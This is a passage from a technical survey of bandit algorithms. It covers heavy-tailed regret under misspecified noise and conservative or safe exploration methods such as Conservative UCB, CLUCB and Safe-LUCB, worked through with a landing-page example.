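If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent is −1/2, and the probability of missing the best arm for most of 10,000 rounds rises from roughly one in 10,000 to roughly one in 100. Over $n$ rounds, a probability of $n^{-1/2}$ for a loss proportional to $n$ contributes about $\sqrt n$ to the expected regret, which therefore grows at least roughly that fast. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, the regret grows at least about as fast as $n^{3/4}$. Even a slight underestimate of the variance turns logarithmic growth into growth as a power of $n$.

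An operator who checks a handful of test runs will probably see nothing wrong. Fan and Glynn also proved that, with probability one, the number of times KL-UCB plays a bad arm eventually settles at the usual multiple of $\ln n$, even when the assumed variance is wrong. With an assumed variance of 1 and a gap of 0.1, a typical run loses about $20\ln n$, or 184 after 10,000 rounds, whether the true variance is 1, 2 or 4. The average loss grows faster because at any time a few runs are still stuck on a bad arm, and those runs lose in proportion to $n$.

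The theorem does not give the constants that determine how soon the average gets worse. If they are about 1 and the true variance is twice the assumed variance, the stuck runs add $0.1\sqrt n$ to the average, which exceeds $20\ln n$ only after about ten million rounds. If the true variance is four times the assumed variance, their contribution exceeds $20\ln n$ after about 25,000 rounds. A small error in the variance may therefore have little effect on the average over the life of a real project, although the rare runs become more common long before the average gets worse.

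### When bad rewards come in clusters

The variance can be right and the independence of the rewards wrong. Suppose an arm is a machine whose output tends to stay high or low for a while. A standard model makes each reward depend partly on the previous one from the same arm, with autocorrelation $\beta$ between successive rewards. Fan and Glynn proved that if KL-UCB ignores this dependence but assumes the correct variance for each single reward, its exponent is at least

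$$-\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

With an autocorrelation of 0.5 this is −1/3, so the average regret grows at least roughly as fast as $n^{2/3}$. Correlated errors cancel out more slowly, so at $\beta=0.5$ the average of many rewards has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. The learner is therefore in the same position as one that assumed a third of the true variance. The result is only a lower bound on the tail, though the paper's simulations suggest it is accurate. It also assumes that an arm's state changes only when the learner plays that arm, which fits a machine that wears with use better than a market that moves by itself.

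Correlation between clicks also makes large losses more likely. Suppose a visitor to the better page clicks with probability 2/3 if the previous visitor to it clicked, and with probability 1/2 if not. The overall click rate is still 0.6 and the autocorrelation is only 1/6, but each further miss in a row now has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.4, which raises the exponent from −1.32 to −1 or higher. For click rates of 0.8 and 0.7, Fan and Glynn calculate an exponent of −1.34 with independent rewards, −1.00 with an autocorrelation of 0.125 and −0.58 with an autocorrelation of 0.375. A website whose traffic arrives in batches, such as from different newsletters, could easily have correlations of this size.

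### The price of a lighter tail

The remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB by dividing the divergence by $1+b$ for some chosen $b>0$, so that the index becomes, apart from a small correction to the logarithm,

$$\max\left\{q : n_i\,d(\hat\mu_i,q) \le (1+b)\ln t\right\}$$

The algorithm now needs $1+b$ times as much evidence before it gives up on an arm. As a result, it plays each bad arm about $1+b$ times as often, and the exponent of the tail drops to $-(1+b)$ or lower. For normal rewards and two arms, the exponents are:

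| $b$ | Regret, as a multiple of the Lai–Robbins rate | Variance correct | True variance doubled | Autocorrelation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | −3/2 | −1 |

The proofs for the last column show only that the exponent is at least the value given. Fan and Glynn proved that extra exploration restores logarithmic regret when rewards are dependent, but only for rewards that take finitely many values and follow certain Markov chains. If the assumed variance is wrong, the regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most $1+b$ times the assumed one. This holds for all subgaussian rewards, not only normal ones.

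No algorithm can get the same protection with less average regret. Fan and Glynn proved that if the tail exponent is at most $-(1+b)$ on every problem in a class, the average regret must be at least $1+b$ times the Lai–Robbins rate. They call the increase modest because the regret remains a multiple of $\ln n$. The operator still has to choose $b$ without knowing how wrong the assumptions are. Setting $b=1$ is enough if the noise variance is twice the assumed value, but not if it is three times that value.

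*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) defines a light-tailed policy as one for which the probability of a loss proportional to $n$ is at most about $e^{-n^\beta}$ for some $\beta>0$, which shrinks faster than any power of $n$. Such a policy cannot have logarithmic regret. The comparison of real and imaginary problems shows that a learner that tries an apparently bad arm $N$ times before giving up misses the best arm with a probability of at least about $e^{-cN}$, so $N$ must grow like $n^\beta$ to reduce this probability to $e^{-n^\beta}$. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, analysed this trade-off for losses of every size and found that allowing more average regret makes a lighter tail possible.

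They also found that knowing the number of rounds $n$ in advance can help. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* gives the example of UCB-Horizon, which uses $\ln n$ in its bonus where UCB-V uses $\ln t$. The probability that UCB-Horizon's regret exceeds a certain multiple of $\ln n$ is at most $C'/n$, compared with a power of $1/\ln n$ for UCB-V.

The same change to KL-UCB shows why this works. After ten misses, the better page's index at visitor 20 is 0.26 with $\ln t$, but 0.60 with $\ln 10{,}000$, where 10,000 is the planned number of visitors. With the higher index, the learner tries the page again soon instead of waiting for hundreds of other visitors. Audibert conjectured that no algorithm could have such a light tail without knowing the number of rounds.

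### Protecting early rounds against protecting rare runs

UCB-Horizon gets its lighter tail by moving exploration to the beginning, when Zonlex can least tolerate it. Protecting against rare bad runs requires more tries of arms that look bad, which makes it hard to also protect the early rounds by limiting tries of arms that might be bad.

In the five-page example, UCB1 loses about 81 clicks in the first 1,000 visitors and 265 in the first 10,000, by the earlier estimate. With a bonus half as wide, which is close to what KL-UCB would use for these click rates, the losses are about 41 and 87. The narrower bonus does better in typical runs, but its tail exponent is about −1.7 instead of −6.9, so very large losses are more likely.

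For this website, the narrower bonus is the better choice if the clicks are independent. Even with KL-UCB itself, whose tail is somewhat heavier, the probability of missing the better page for most of 10,000 visitors is only a few in a million. Such a run loses 800 clicks or more, but this risk adds less than a hundredth of a click to the average loss, while the larger bonus that protects against it adds 178. A larger bonus makes more sense when the operator knows little about how noisy the rewards are, or when a single bad run would be ruinous.

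Extra exploration also uses up more of Zonlex's margin. In the first 1,000 rounds, UCB1 shows the worse pages to about 165 more visitors than the method with the narrower bonus. Each of those visits cancels the margin gained from one visit to the default page, so if Zonlex relies on the default to build up its margin, it has to show the default to about 165 more visitors first.

A learner can still have both kinds of protection if it explores a lot but does so late. The proofs don't require the extra tries to come at the start, as long as they come early enough for the learner to benefit from what it finds. A short project may not have that much time, and until the extra tries are over, the company loses 0.1 clicks on every visitor who sees the default instead of the better page.

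## Proofs about keeping total reward near a baseline

A learner can put off exploring until it can afford the losses. What it can afford depends on what Wu and colleagues call the budget, the margin by which its total mean reward exceeds Zonlex's requirement of $1-\alpha$ times the default's total:

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

The constraint holds as long as $Z_t$ never falls below zero. Each visit to the default page adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, or 0.05 clicks for Zonlex. The learner cannot calculate its budget because it does not know the means of the other pages. Yet it has to show that trying a page it knows nothing about will not take the budget below zero.

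### BudgetFirst

The crudest plan is to show the default until the company could meet its target even if every later visitor ignored the page. With a 10% allowance, that takes 90% of the planned time. BudgetFirst, which Wu and colleagues use as a point of comparison, shortens the wait by relying on a regret theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a suitable version of UCB loses at most

$$R_{\text{worst}} = O\left(\sqrt{Kn\ln\frac{\ln n}{\delta}}\right)$$

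over $n$ rounds, where $K$ now counts only the alternatives to the default. BudgetFirst plays the default until it has saved this amount, which takes about $R_{\text{worst}}/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds, and then runs UCB without further checks.

With four alternatives and 10,000 visitors, $\sqrt{Kn}$ is 200. Even without the constant and the logarithm, the company would show only the default to its first 4,000 visitors. If the default is much worse than the best page, BudgetFirst's regret is about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ times UCB's, or 20 times for Zonlex. BudgetFirst builds up enough budget to cover the worst case before it tries any alternative, and it ignores the reward from the alternatives during exploration.

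### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB alternates between saving and exploring. In its basic version, the learner knows the default's mean. Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate an interval for every alternative. After $s$ plays the half-width is $\sqrt{\psi(s)/s}$, with $\psi(s) = 2\ln(Ks^3/\delta)$. If the lower bound $\lambda_i$ is negative, replace it with zero, because no mean is below zero. Both bounds for the default equal $\mu_0$.
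2. Find the arm $J$ with the highest upper bound, as UCB does.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the budget if the learner plays $J$, valuing every past play at its arm's current lower bound:

$$\xi_t = \sum_{i} T_i(t-1)\,\lambda_i + \lambda_J - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

4. Play $J$ if $\xi_t$ is at least zero. Otherwise play the default.

If all the intervals contain the true means, the true budget is at least $\xi_t$, so playing an arm that passes the test cannot make the true budget negative. Playing the default always increases the budget. The constraint therefore holds in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. This argument doesn't depend on how the learner chose $J$, so the same test would also protect Zonlex's total if LUCB proposed the pages.

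At the start, each alternative has a lower bound of zero, so the learner must assume that a visitor who sees a new page won't click. Nine visits to the default are worth 4.5 clicks, which is exactly what Zonlex requires after ten visitors, so the tenth visitor can see a new page. With an allowance of 1%, the requirement after 100 visitors is 49.5 clicks, so the learner needs 99 visits to the default first. In general, with an allowance of $\alpha$, it needs $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ visits to the default first, whatever the default's mean is.

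### How long the learner stays cautious

The algorithm learns almost nothing about a page from one visitor, so it must send nine more visitors to the default before the next trial. Conservative UCB therefore begins by sending 10% of the traffic to the alternatives, as Zonlex's A/B test would.

A page's lower bound stays at zero until the half-width is smaller than the page's average. With four alternatives, an error probability of 0.01 and an average of 0.6, this takes 112 plays, since $\psi(112)$ is 40.3 and $\sqrt{40.3/112}$ is just under 0.6. If every average stays at its true mean, the better page reaches this point after about 2,800 visitors, about 2,550 of whom saw the default. The true budget is then about 136 clicks, enough for 2,700 visits to a worse page, but the learner cannot prove that it has any budget.

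Progress is quicker after that, because $\xi_t$ is computed with past plays valued at the current lower bound, so a narrower interval also raises the value of the page's earlier plays. After about 700 plays of the better page, each further play adds to the budget that the learner can prove. By the same estimate, the learner plays the default for the last time near visitor 12,700. Its regret after 10,000 visitors is about 970 clicks, only slightly below the 1,000 from always showing the default.

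Most of this caution comes from the width of the intervals. The formula for $\psi$ allows for noise with $R=1$, but clicks have $R=1/2$, so Zonlex could halve every half-width. The better page's lower bound would then rise above zero after 22 plays instead of 112, and Zonlex would show the default for the last time near visitor 2,600. The regret after 10,000 visitors would be about 300 clicks, with the same constraint and error probability. The narrower intervals are safe only if the noise assumption is right, since the safety proof relies on them.

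### What the constraint costs

Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB meets the constraint in every round and has regret of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L = \psi(n)$ is the logarithmic term from the intervals. The first part is the usual regret of UCB. The second is the price of the constraint, which Conservative UCB adds to the regret where BudgetFirst multiplies it.

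To see where the second part comes from, consider the last round in which the learner plays the default. The budget test failed in that round, so everything the default had saved, $\alpha\mu_0$ per play, was less than the shortfall that the alternatives might have caused. That shortfall is limited. UCB plays a bad arm at most about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ times, while the uncertainty about a good arm's total grows more slowly than the reward it brings in. Dividing the largest possible shortfall by $\alpha\mu_0$ limits the number of default plays, and each of these costs $\Delta_0$, the default's gap. The penalty is then at most

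$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{6L\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0\,w_i}$$

plus a small term without $L$, where $w_i$ is the larger of $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_0-\Delta_i$. For the five pages this is $300L$, compared with $60L$ for the ordinary UCB part. Since $L$ is 67 at 10,000 visitors, the total bound is about 24,000 clicks, more than twice the number of visitors. It falls below the loss from always showing the default only after more than 300,000 visitors. The theorem is more useful for showing how the price changes: halving the allowance $\alpha$ doubles it.

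The regret has the same order even if the learner has to estimate the default's mean. The first trial of an alternative still comes after nine rounds, because playing the default in nine rounds out of ten earns 90% of the default's total, whatever its mean is. Later, the learner compares the alternatives' lower bounds with an upper bound for the default.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Take any algorithm whose average total after $n$ rounds is at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 n$ on every problem. If $n$ is large enough, Wu and colleagues showed that on some problem its expected regret is at least

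$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{(16e+8)\,\alpha\mu_0},\; \sqrt{\frac{Kn}{16e+8}}\right\}$$

where $16e+8$ is about 51.5. This matches the upper bound apart from constants and $L$. For Zonlex's default and four alternatives over 10,000 rounds, the first term is the larger one only if the allowance is below about 0.6%.

For small allowances, the proof starts from a problem in which every alternative is worse than the default by the same gap $\Delta$. The constraint limits the regret on this problem to $\alpha\mu_0 n$. Finding out whether one of the alternatives is in fact better takes at least about $1/(4\Delta^2)$ tries of each, which would add up to a regret of $K/(4\Delta)$. If the gap is as small as $K/(4\alpha\mu_0 n)$, the constraint rules out this much testing. The learner must then test some alternative too little, and it has large regret on the problem where that alternative is the best arm.

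### Meeting the requirement only at the end

This lower bound uses the constraint only in the final round, so in the worst case the company gains almost nothing by dropping the constraint for earlier rounds. On some problems the difference can be large, because a learner that only has to meet the constraint at the end can explore from the start.

A requirement on the final total limits the regret measured against the default, rather than against the best arm. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, asked how small this regret can be for one favoured arm, and what the others must give up. Let $B_i$ be the most that the learner can lose on average over $n$ rounds compared with always playing arm $i$, whatever the means are. Apart from constant factors, the achievable combinations are those in which every arm satisfies

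$$B_i \ge \min\left\{n,\; \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{n}{B_j}\right\}$$

The boundary of this set is the Pareto frontier, where the learner cannot reduce one $B_i$ without increasing another.

A rough calculation explains the formula. To lose no more than $B_j$ when arm $j$ is the best, the learner must detect a lead of about $B_j/n$ per round, which takes about $(n/B_j)^2$ plays of arm $j$. If arm $j$ is instead worse than the favourite by this amount, those plays lose about $n/B_j$ in total. Adding these losses over all the other arms gives the least the learner can lose against its favourite.

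With five pages and 10,000 visitors, equal treatment gives a $B_i$ of 200 for each page. Ignoring constants, Zonlex's 10% allowance needs no special treatment for the default, because it permits a loss of 500 against the default by the end. A 1% allowance permits a loss of only 50, which raises $B_i$ for each of the other pages to 800. If the company accepted a loss of only 4 clicks, $B_i$ for the others would rise to 10,000, which is as bad as learning nothing. A learner that sees every arm's reward after each round can protect a favourite with little extra loss against the other arms. A bandit learner can't, because it has to give up plays of its favourite to learn about any other arm.

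Lattimore's algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, achieves any point on the frontier up to a constant factor. It plays the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{4}{T_i}\ln_+\frac{n_i}{T_i}} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i}}, \qquad n_i = \frac{n^2}{B_i^2}$$

where $T_i$ counts the plays of arm $i$ so far and $\ln_+$ is the logarithm, or zero if the logarithm is negative. With figures of 50 for the default and 800 for the alternatives, $n_i$ is 40,000 for the default and 156 for each alternative. An alternative's bonus disappears after 156 plays, and its index carries a permanent deduction of 0.08, against 0.005 for the default.

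These adjustments limit the reward lost by playing the alternatives over the whole run, but the index ignores the budget so far. An arm with no plays has an infinite bonus, so the algorithm tries every page at the start, and the alternatives' bonuses are largest in the early rounds. The algorithm can therefore break Zonlex's requirement within the first few visitors and still meet it at the end. Wu and colleagues add that it gives no guarantee for a single run and relies on knowing the default's mean. It also needs to know the number of rounds in advance. The proof has a factor of 252, so the figures of 50 and 800 show how the loss scales and are not guarantees.

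### Actions with features

Conservative UCB has to gather evidence on each page separately. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends it to linear UCB, where all actions share one vector of unknown weights. The paper's algorithm, conservative linear UCB (CLUCB), also allows a baseline policy that shows different pages to different visitors.

CLUCB adds the feature vector of the action that linear UCB proposes to those of all the optimistic actions it has already played. It then finds the weights in its confidence ellipsoid that give this sum the lowest total reward. If this total plus the known rewards from the baseline rounds meets the requirement, CLUCB plays the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the baseline. The learner need not assume that every action is as bad as it could be, because a single set of weights has to cover the whole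 history, and weights that lower the estimated reward of one action may raise that of another.

CLUCB's regret is that of linear UCB, which grows like $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds with $d$ features, plus a penalty that does not grow with $T$. After $m$ optimistic actions, the uncertainty about their total reward is of order $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithms. The margin grows in proportion to $m$, by at least $\alpha r_l + \Delta_l$ per action, where $r_l$ is the baseline's lowest reward and $\Delta_l$ is its smallest gap. Eventually the margin always exceeds the uncertainty, so CLUCB never returns to the baseline.

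Kazerouni and colleagues present this as an improvement on Conservative UCB, whose penalty contains $L$ and so grows with $\ln n$. Part of the difference probably comes from the proofs, because Conservative UCB also stops using the default in the five-page estimate. The constant for CLUCB also contains a logarithm of $1/\delta$. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, point out that researchers usually set $\delta = 1/T$, which makes the penalty grow with the number of rounds. The constant is also very large. For landing pages with 30 features and Zonlex's allowance, it permits about 31 million baseline rounds, and a logarithmic factor increases that number further.

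If the baseline's rewards are unknown, a second version of CLUCB compares the lowest plausible total for the learner with the highest plausible total for the baseline. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that such a comparison can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a new page is identical to the default, and the learner knows only that their common mean is between 0.4 and 0.6. The new page's lower bound minus 90% of the default's upper bound is $0.4 - 0.54 = -0.14$, so the page appears to use up budget. But because the two means are equal and at least 0.4, the new page's mean is at least 0.04 above 90% of the default's.

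Cheng's method instead finds the lowest plausible value of the difference, using the same weights for both pages. It can also re-evaluate the whole history whenever the ellipsoid changes, keeping the old lower bound on the budget if the new one is lower. An operator may add a starting reserve, an amount it agrees to lose. Records from before deployment narrow the ellipsoid but don't add to the budget.

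### Using the rewards already received

The learner can also estimate its budget from its actual income. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, observed that the received total differs from the sum of the mean rewards only by noise, much of which cancels out. They subtract a single allowance for this noise, based on Freedman's inequality for sums of errors that average zero given the past. After $m$ plays of arms other than the baseline, the allowance is

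$$\sigma\sqrt{2m\ell}+\tfrac{2}{3}\ell, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{3m^2}{\delta}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in one reward, like $R$ in the earlier sections.

For example, suppose each of the four alternatives has had 100 visitors and the averages equal the true means, for a total of 180 clicks. With $\sigma = 1/2$ and an error probability of 0.01, the allowance is about 71, so the learner can count on 109 clicks. Conservative UCB, even with halved widths, can count on only 54, because its bound allows for all four pages having been lucky at once. In both cases, the default must make up the difference from the required 180, which takes about 1,430 visits with the new bound and 2,520 with the old one.

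Du and colleagues go further by constraining the received rewards themselves. Their method GenCB plays an alternative only if the total reward so far would meet the requirement even if this play earned nothing, so the constraint holds with certainty. Wu and colleagues had already used this test for adversarial bandits, where rewards may follow any pattern, and proved a penalty of order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. For rewards with fixed means, Du and colleagues proved that the penalty in expected regret does not depend on the number of rounds.

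This certainty depends on GenCB's assumption that the default gives a known, constant reward, or at least that each of its rewards exceeds a known positive minimum. The paper's example, a bank deposit, meets this assumption, but a landing page does not. If the first visitor to the default page doesn't click, Zonlex is already below its target in received clicks, and no algorithm could have prevented it.

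### Choosing among safe arms and checking less often

When UCB's favourite fails the budget test, Conservative UCB goes straight to the default, even if another arm would be both safe and informative. Suppose the default's mean is 0.5 and the budget can cover any arm with a lower bound of at least 0.25. The alternatives have these invented intervals:

| Page | Lower bound | Upper bound | Safe to play? |
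|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | No |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | Yes |
| C | 0.52 | 0.70 | Yes |

Conservative UCB selects A, rejects it and plays the default. Wu and colleagues suggested playing the arm with the highest lower bound instead, which is C. This builds up the budget faster than playing the default. Garcelon and colleagues choose the safe arm with the highest upper bound, which is B, because it might be much better than the default and the learner still has a lot to find out about it.

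They combined this rule with their noise allowance in an algorithm called CLUCB2, a name Kazerouni and colleagues had already used for their version of CLUCB for unknown baselines. The new algorithm's regret bound has the same order as CLUCB's. For ordinary bandits, a better order is impossible because Conservative UCB already matches the worst-case lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so any advantage has to appear on particular problems.

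Garcelon and colleagues also relaxed the constraint. Their second algorithm has to meet it only at checkpoints $T$ rounds apart, since a manager may look at the results only every few days. Before each play, it checks whether it could still reach the target if it followed the baseline until the next checkpoint. With checkpoints every 100 visitors, Zonlex could show new pages to its first ten visitors and still reach the target by showing the baseline page to the other 90, even if none of the first ten clicked. Under the original constraint, only the tenth visitor could see a new page. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the penalty in the regret bound disappears. If a checkpoint can come at any time, the learner has to meet the requirement in every round, as under the original constraint.

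### Nonlinear rewards and reinforcement learning

All the linear methods depend on having the right features. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, argue that UCB methods are ineffective for the many practical problems in which costs are a nonlinear function of the features. They require the learner's cost to be at most $1+\alpha$ times the baseline's. They use a regression model, which may be nonlinear, instead of confidence intervals for each action, and they choose actions by inverse gap weighting. This rule picks actions at random, giving an action a lower probability the further its predicted result falls short of the best prediction. Whether the total cost stays within the limit then depends on how accurate the model's predictions are overall.

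*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the constraint to learners that show a user two items and receive only the user's preference between them. Only the better item of each pair counts towards the total, so a pair that includes the baseline item always meets the requirement, however bad the other item is. Counting only the better item makes sense if users ignore the item they like less, but not if a bad item can do harm.

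In reinforcement learning, actions have lasting effects, so Zonlex's budget would have to cover whole policies. The learner could build up the budget by following the baseline for some episodes, then try a new policy if a lower bound on its total reward were high enough. In 2016 Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier work that kept such a constraint during learning, and Garcelon and colleagues still listed reinforcement learning as future work. Cheng cites a 2021 framework by Yunchang Yang and colleagues that covers conservative bandits and reinforcement learning together.

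The bandit proofs assume that the default action stays available and as good as before, so that the learner can always rebuild its budget. This assumption still holds if every episode starts afresh. But if an action in the first episode can permanently damage the machine, the baseline policy may never again earn as much reward as it used to, and budget saved in earlier rounds can't reverse the damage.

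### When early gains pay for later losses

A learner that does well builds up a large margin, and the constraint does not limit how it uses that margin. After 10,000 visitors to the better page, Zonlex has a margin of 1,500 clicks. It could then show a worse page to 30,000 visitors in a row, or a page that never gets a click to 3,333, without violating the constraint. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), which also lets the learner build up margin by beating its baseline, acknowledges that a bound on the cumulative loss does not make each chosen item safe.

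Conservative UCB would not normally do this, because UCB soon stops playing arms that are clearly bad. This protection comes from how UCB chooses arms, not from the constraint, and it depends on click rates staying the same. If the better page breaks after months of good results, the algorithm will keep sending visitors to it for a while because its average is still high, and the budget test will keep passing because the old margin covers the new losses. This is acceptable to a company that cares only about cash, since it did earn the margin, but visitors who get the broken page gain nothing from earlier visitors' clicks.

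One alternative is to add up the shortfalls without subtracting the gains. If $g_t$ is the amount by which round $t$ exceeds its limit, negative when the round stays within it, the learner then has to keep

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max(0, g_t)$$

small. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves guarantees of this kind for a limit on costs, using general regression models. Each visit to a 0.4 page would count as a shortfall of 0.05 against Zonlex's 0.45, however well the company had done before. The sum limits how much harm the learner can do in total, but still permits some.

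A stricter rule applies the limit to every round. Takemura (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits*, cites safety and fairness as reasons to require good enough rewards each time. Both *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) require the mean reward of every action taken to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. Extra reward from earlier rounds then cannot make up for a later shortfall, so the learner needs evidence that an action is good enough before first trying it.

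## Proofs about limits on every single action

Most methods for keeping every action within a limit are optimistic about the reward and pessimistic about the limit. The learner may take an action only if the action would respect the limit under the worst values consistent with the data. Among the permitted actions, it takes the one that would have the highest reward under the most favourable values consistent with the data.

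In the introduction's example, a floor of 0.45 clicks keeps the learner on the default page, because trying one of the five pages gives no information about the others. To move beyond the default, the learner needs safe actions that also provide information about untried ones.

### Safe-LUCB

Amani and colleagues get this from a linear model. In Safe-LUCB, an action $x$ has an expected loss of $\mu^\top x$, where $\mu$ is an unknown vector, and every action must satisfy

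$$\mu^\top B x \le c$$

for a matrix $B$ and a positive number $c$ that the learner knows. The learner never observes the left-hand side, but it does observe the loss, with noise. Each loss tells it something about the limit because both depend on $\mu$. Since the goal is a low loss, optimism here means assuming the lowest loss that the data allow.

The algorithm has two phases:

1. The learner knows that the length of $\mu$ is at most $S$. Every action with $\|Bx\| \le c/S$ is therefore safe whatever $\mu$ is. For a fixed number of rounds, the learner plays random actions from this set.
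2. After that, it computes the confidence ellipsoid $C_t$ of linear UCB in every round and keeps only the actions that are safe for every vector in it. From these it picks the action with the lowest optimistic loss:

$$D_t = \{x : v^\top Bx \le c \text{ for all } v \in C_t\}, \qquad x_t = \underset{x\in D_t}{\arg\min}\;\min_{v\in C_t} v^\top x$$

If the ellipsoid contains $\mu$ in every round, which has probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never breaks the limit.

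A one-dimensional example shows how this caution reduces performance. Suppose a grid operator sends its customers a price signal $x$ between −1 and 1, which changes demand by $0.8x$ on average. The operator wants demand to be as low as possible, but the power stations cannot run below a minimum output, so the change must stay at or above −0.5. The best signal is −0.5/0.8 = −0.625. If the operator knows only that the coefficient is between 0.7 and 0.9, it must allow for 0.9 and choose −0.5/0.9 = −0.556. Demand then falls by 0.444 on average, which is 0.056 less per round than the best signal achieves.

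Getting an interval that narrow takes thousands of rounds. With $S = 1$, the learner can start with signals between −0.5 and 0.5. If it sends either −0.5 or 0.5 at random each round, with noise of $R = 1/2$ and an error probability of 0.05, the ellipsoid formula gives a half-width of 0.1 after about 2,800 rounds. A learner that drew evenly from the whole range would need about 9,000, because smaller signals are harder to distinguish from the noise.

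The random signals leave demand unchanged on average, so the 2,800 rounds have a regret of about 1,400. Sending −0.5 every time would give the same information with a regret of 280. Random play is wasteful with one feature, but with many features the learner also has to try directions that look unpromising, because the limit may depend on them.

The initial safe set depends entirely on $S$. If the operator wrongly believed that the effect was at most 0.6, Safe-LUCB would treat −0.833 as safe, and demand could fall by 0.667 in the first round. A bound that is far too high avoids this harm but slows learning. With $S = 5$, only signals between −0.1 and 0.1 are safe at the start, and each provides a twenty-fifth of the information.

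### How much the limit adds to regret

The regret proof for linear UCB requires the chosen action's optimistic value to be at least as high as the best action's true value. This can fail in Safe-LUCB because the best action may not yet be provably safe. Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety".

Whether this loss disappears depends on the slack $\Delta = c - \mu^\top Bx^*$, which is how far the best action $x^*$ is from the limit. In the example the slack is zero, because the best signal lowers demand by exactly 0.5. If the equipment cannot send signals below −0.55, the best signal lowers demand by 0.44, which leaves a slack of 0.06. The learner then only has to establish that the effect is below 0.5/0.55, or 0.909, for the limit to stop causing any loss.

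If the learner knows the slack $\Delta$, it is enough to play randomly for a number of rounds proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The total regret over $T$ rounds is then of order $\sqrt T$, as in linear UCB. But for a slack of 0.06 and 100,000 rounds in total, the formula gives about 75,000 rounds of random play. The number is this large partly because it has to cover unlucky estimates and partly because the proof uses rough inequalities.

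With no slack, or an unknown amount, the guarantee is weaker. After $T'$ rounds of random play, the learner's uncertainty about $\mu$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$, and so is its loss in each later round. The total is about

$$T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}}$$

which is smallest when $T'$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, and the regret then grows at the same rate. This is the balance that an explore-first method has to strike, and for a million rounds it means 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

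The calculation assumes that the learner learns nothing after the random phase. In the example, it does keep learning, because every signal of −0.556 also provides information about the effect. After another 10,000 rounds, the loss is down to about 0.026 a round. The proof cannot assume this in general, since the actions that Safe-LUCB chooses may not explore the direction that matters for the limit. Amani and colleagues left open whether a better rate was possible. They also proposed a variant that estimates the slack during random play and ends that phase early if there is enough, but gave no separate regret analysis for it.

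Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, obtained $\sqrt T$ without any slack at the best action. Their learner observes each action's cost as well as its reward, with noise, and knows one safe action whose cost $c_0$ is below the limit $\tau$. Suppose the best action costs exactly $\tau$, but the data allow a cost as high as $\tau + w$. A mixture that puts weight

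$$\gamma = \frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+w}$$

on the best action and the rest on the safe one is then provably safe. In the price example, doing nothing costs 0, the limit is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.0625. The weight is 0.889, and 0.889 × −0.625 is the familiar signal of −0.556.

The mixture earns less than the best action, by an amount at most proportional to $w/(\tau-c_0)$. The algorithm enlarges the bonus on rewards enough to cover this shortfall, so some permitted choice always has an estimated reward, including the bonus, at least as high as the best action's true reward. The usual proof for linear UCB then applies and gives regret of order $d\sqrt T/(\tau-c_0)$, where $d$ is the number of features.

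This guarantee limits the average cost of a random choice among actions, not the cost of each action the learner takes, which matters for safety. For the five pages with a floor of 0.45, the learner could show each visitor an untried page with 10% probability, since the average would be at least 0.45 even if nobody clicked on that page. Each visitor's expected result is acceptable, but some visitors still get a bad page.

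### Staying near a baseline in every round

Sometimes the learner can mix the actions themselves, as a doctor can combine a standard treatment with a little of a new one. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) uses such mixtures to keep every action's mean reward above a floor $b$. The learner starts with a baseline action whose mean reward is at least $b_0 > b$, and it may give up at most $b_0-b$ in any one round.

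Their algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), explores by moving a fixed fraction of the way from a safe action towards a random one. In one of their examples, the baseline earns 2.24, the floor is 80% of that, and no two actions can differ in mean reward by more than 2. Moving 22.4% of the way lowers the mean reward by at most 0.448, which is exactly the gap between the baseline and the floor. As data accumulate, the learner replaces the baseline with the action that has the highest lower confidence bound, if that bound is at least $b_0$. It then explores around an action that may be much better than the baseline.

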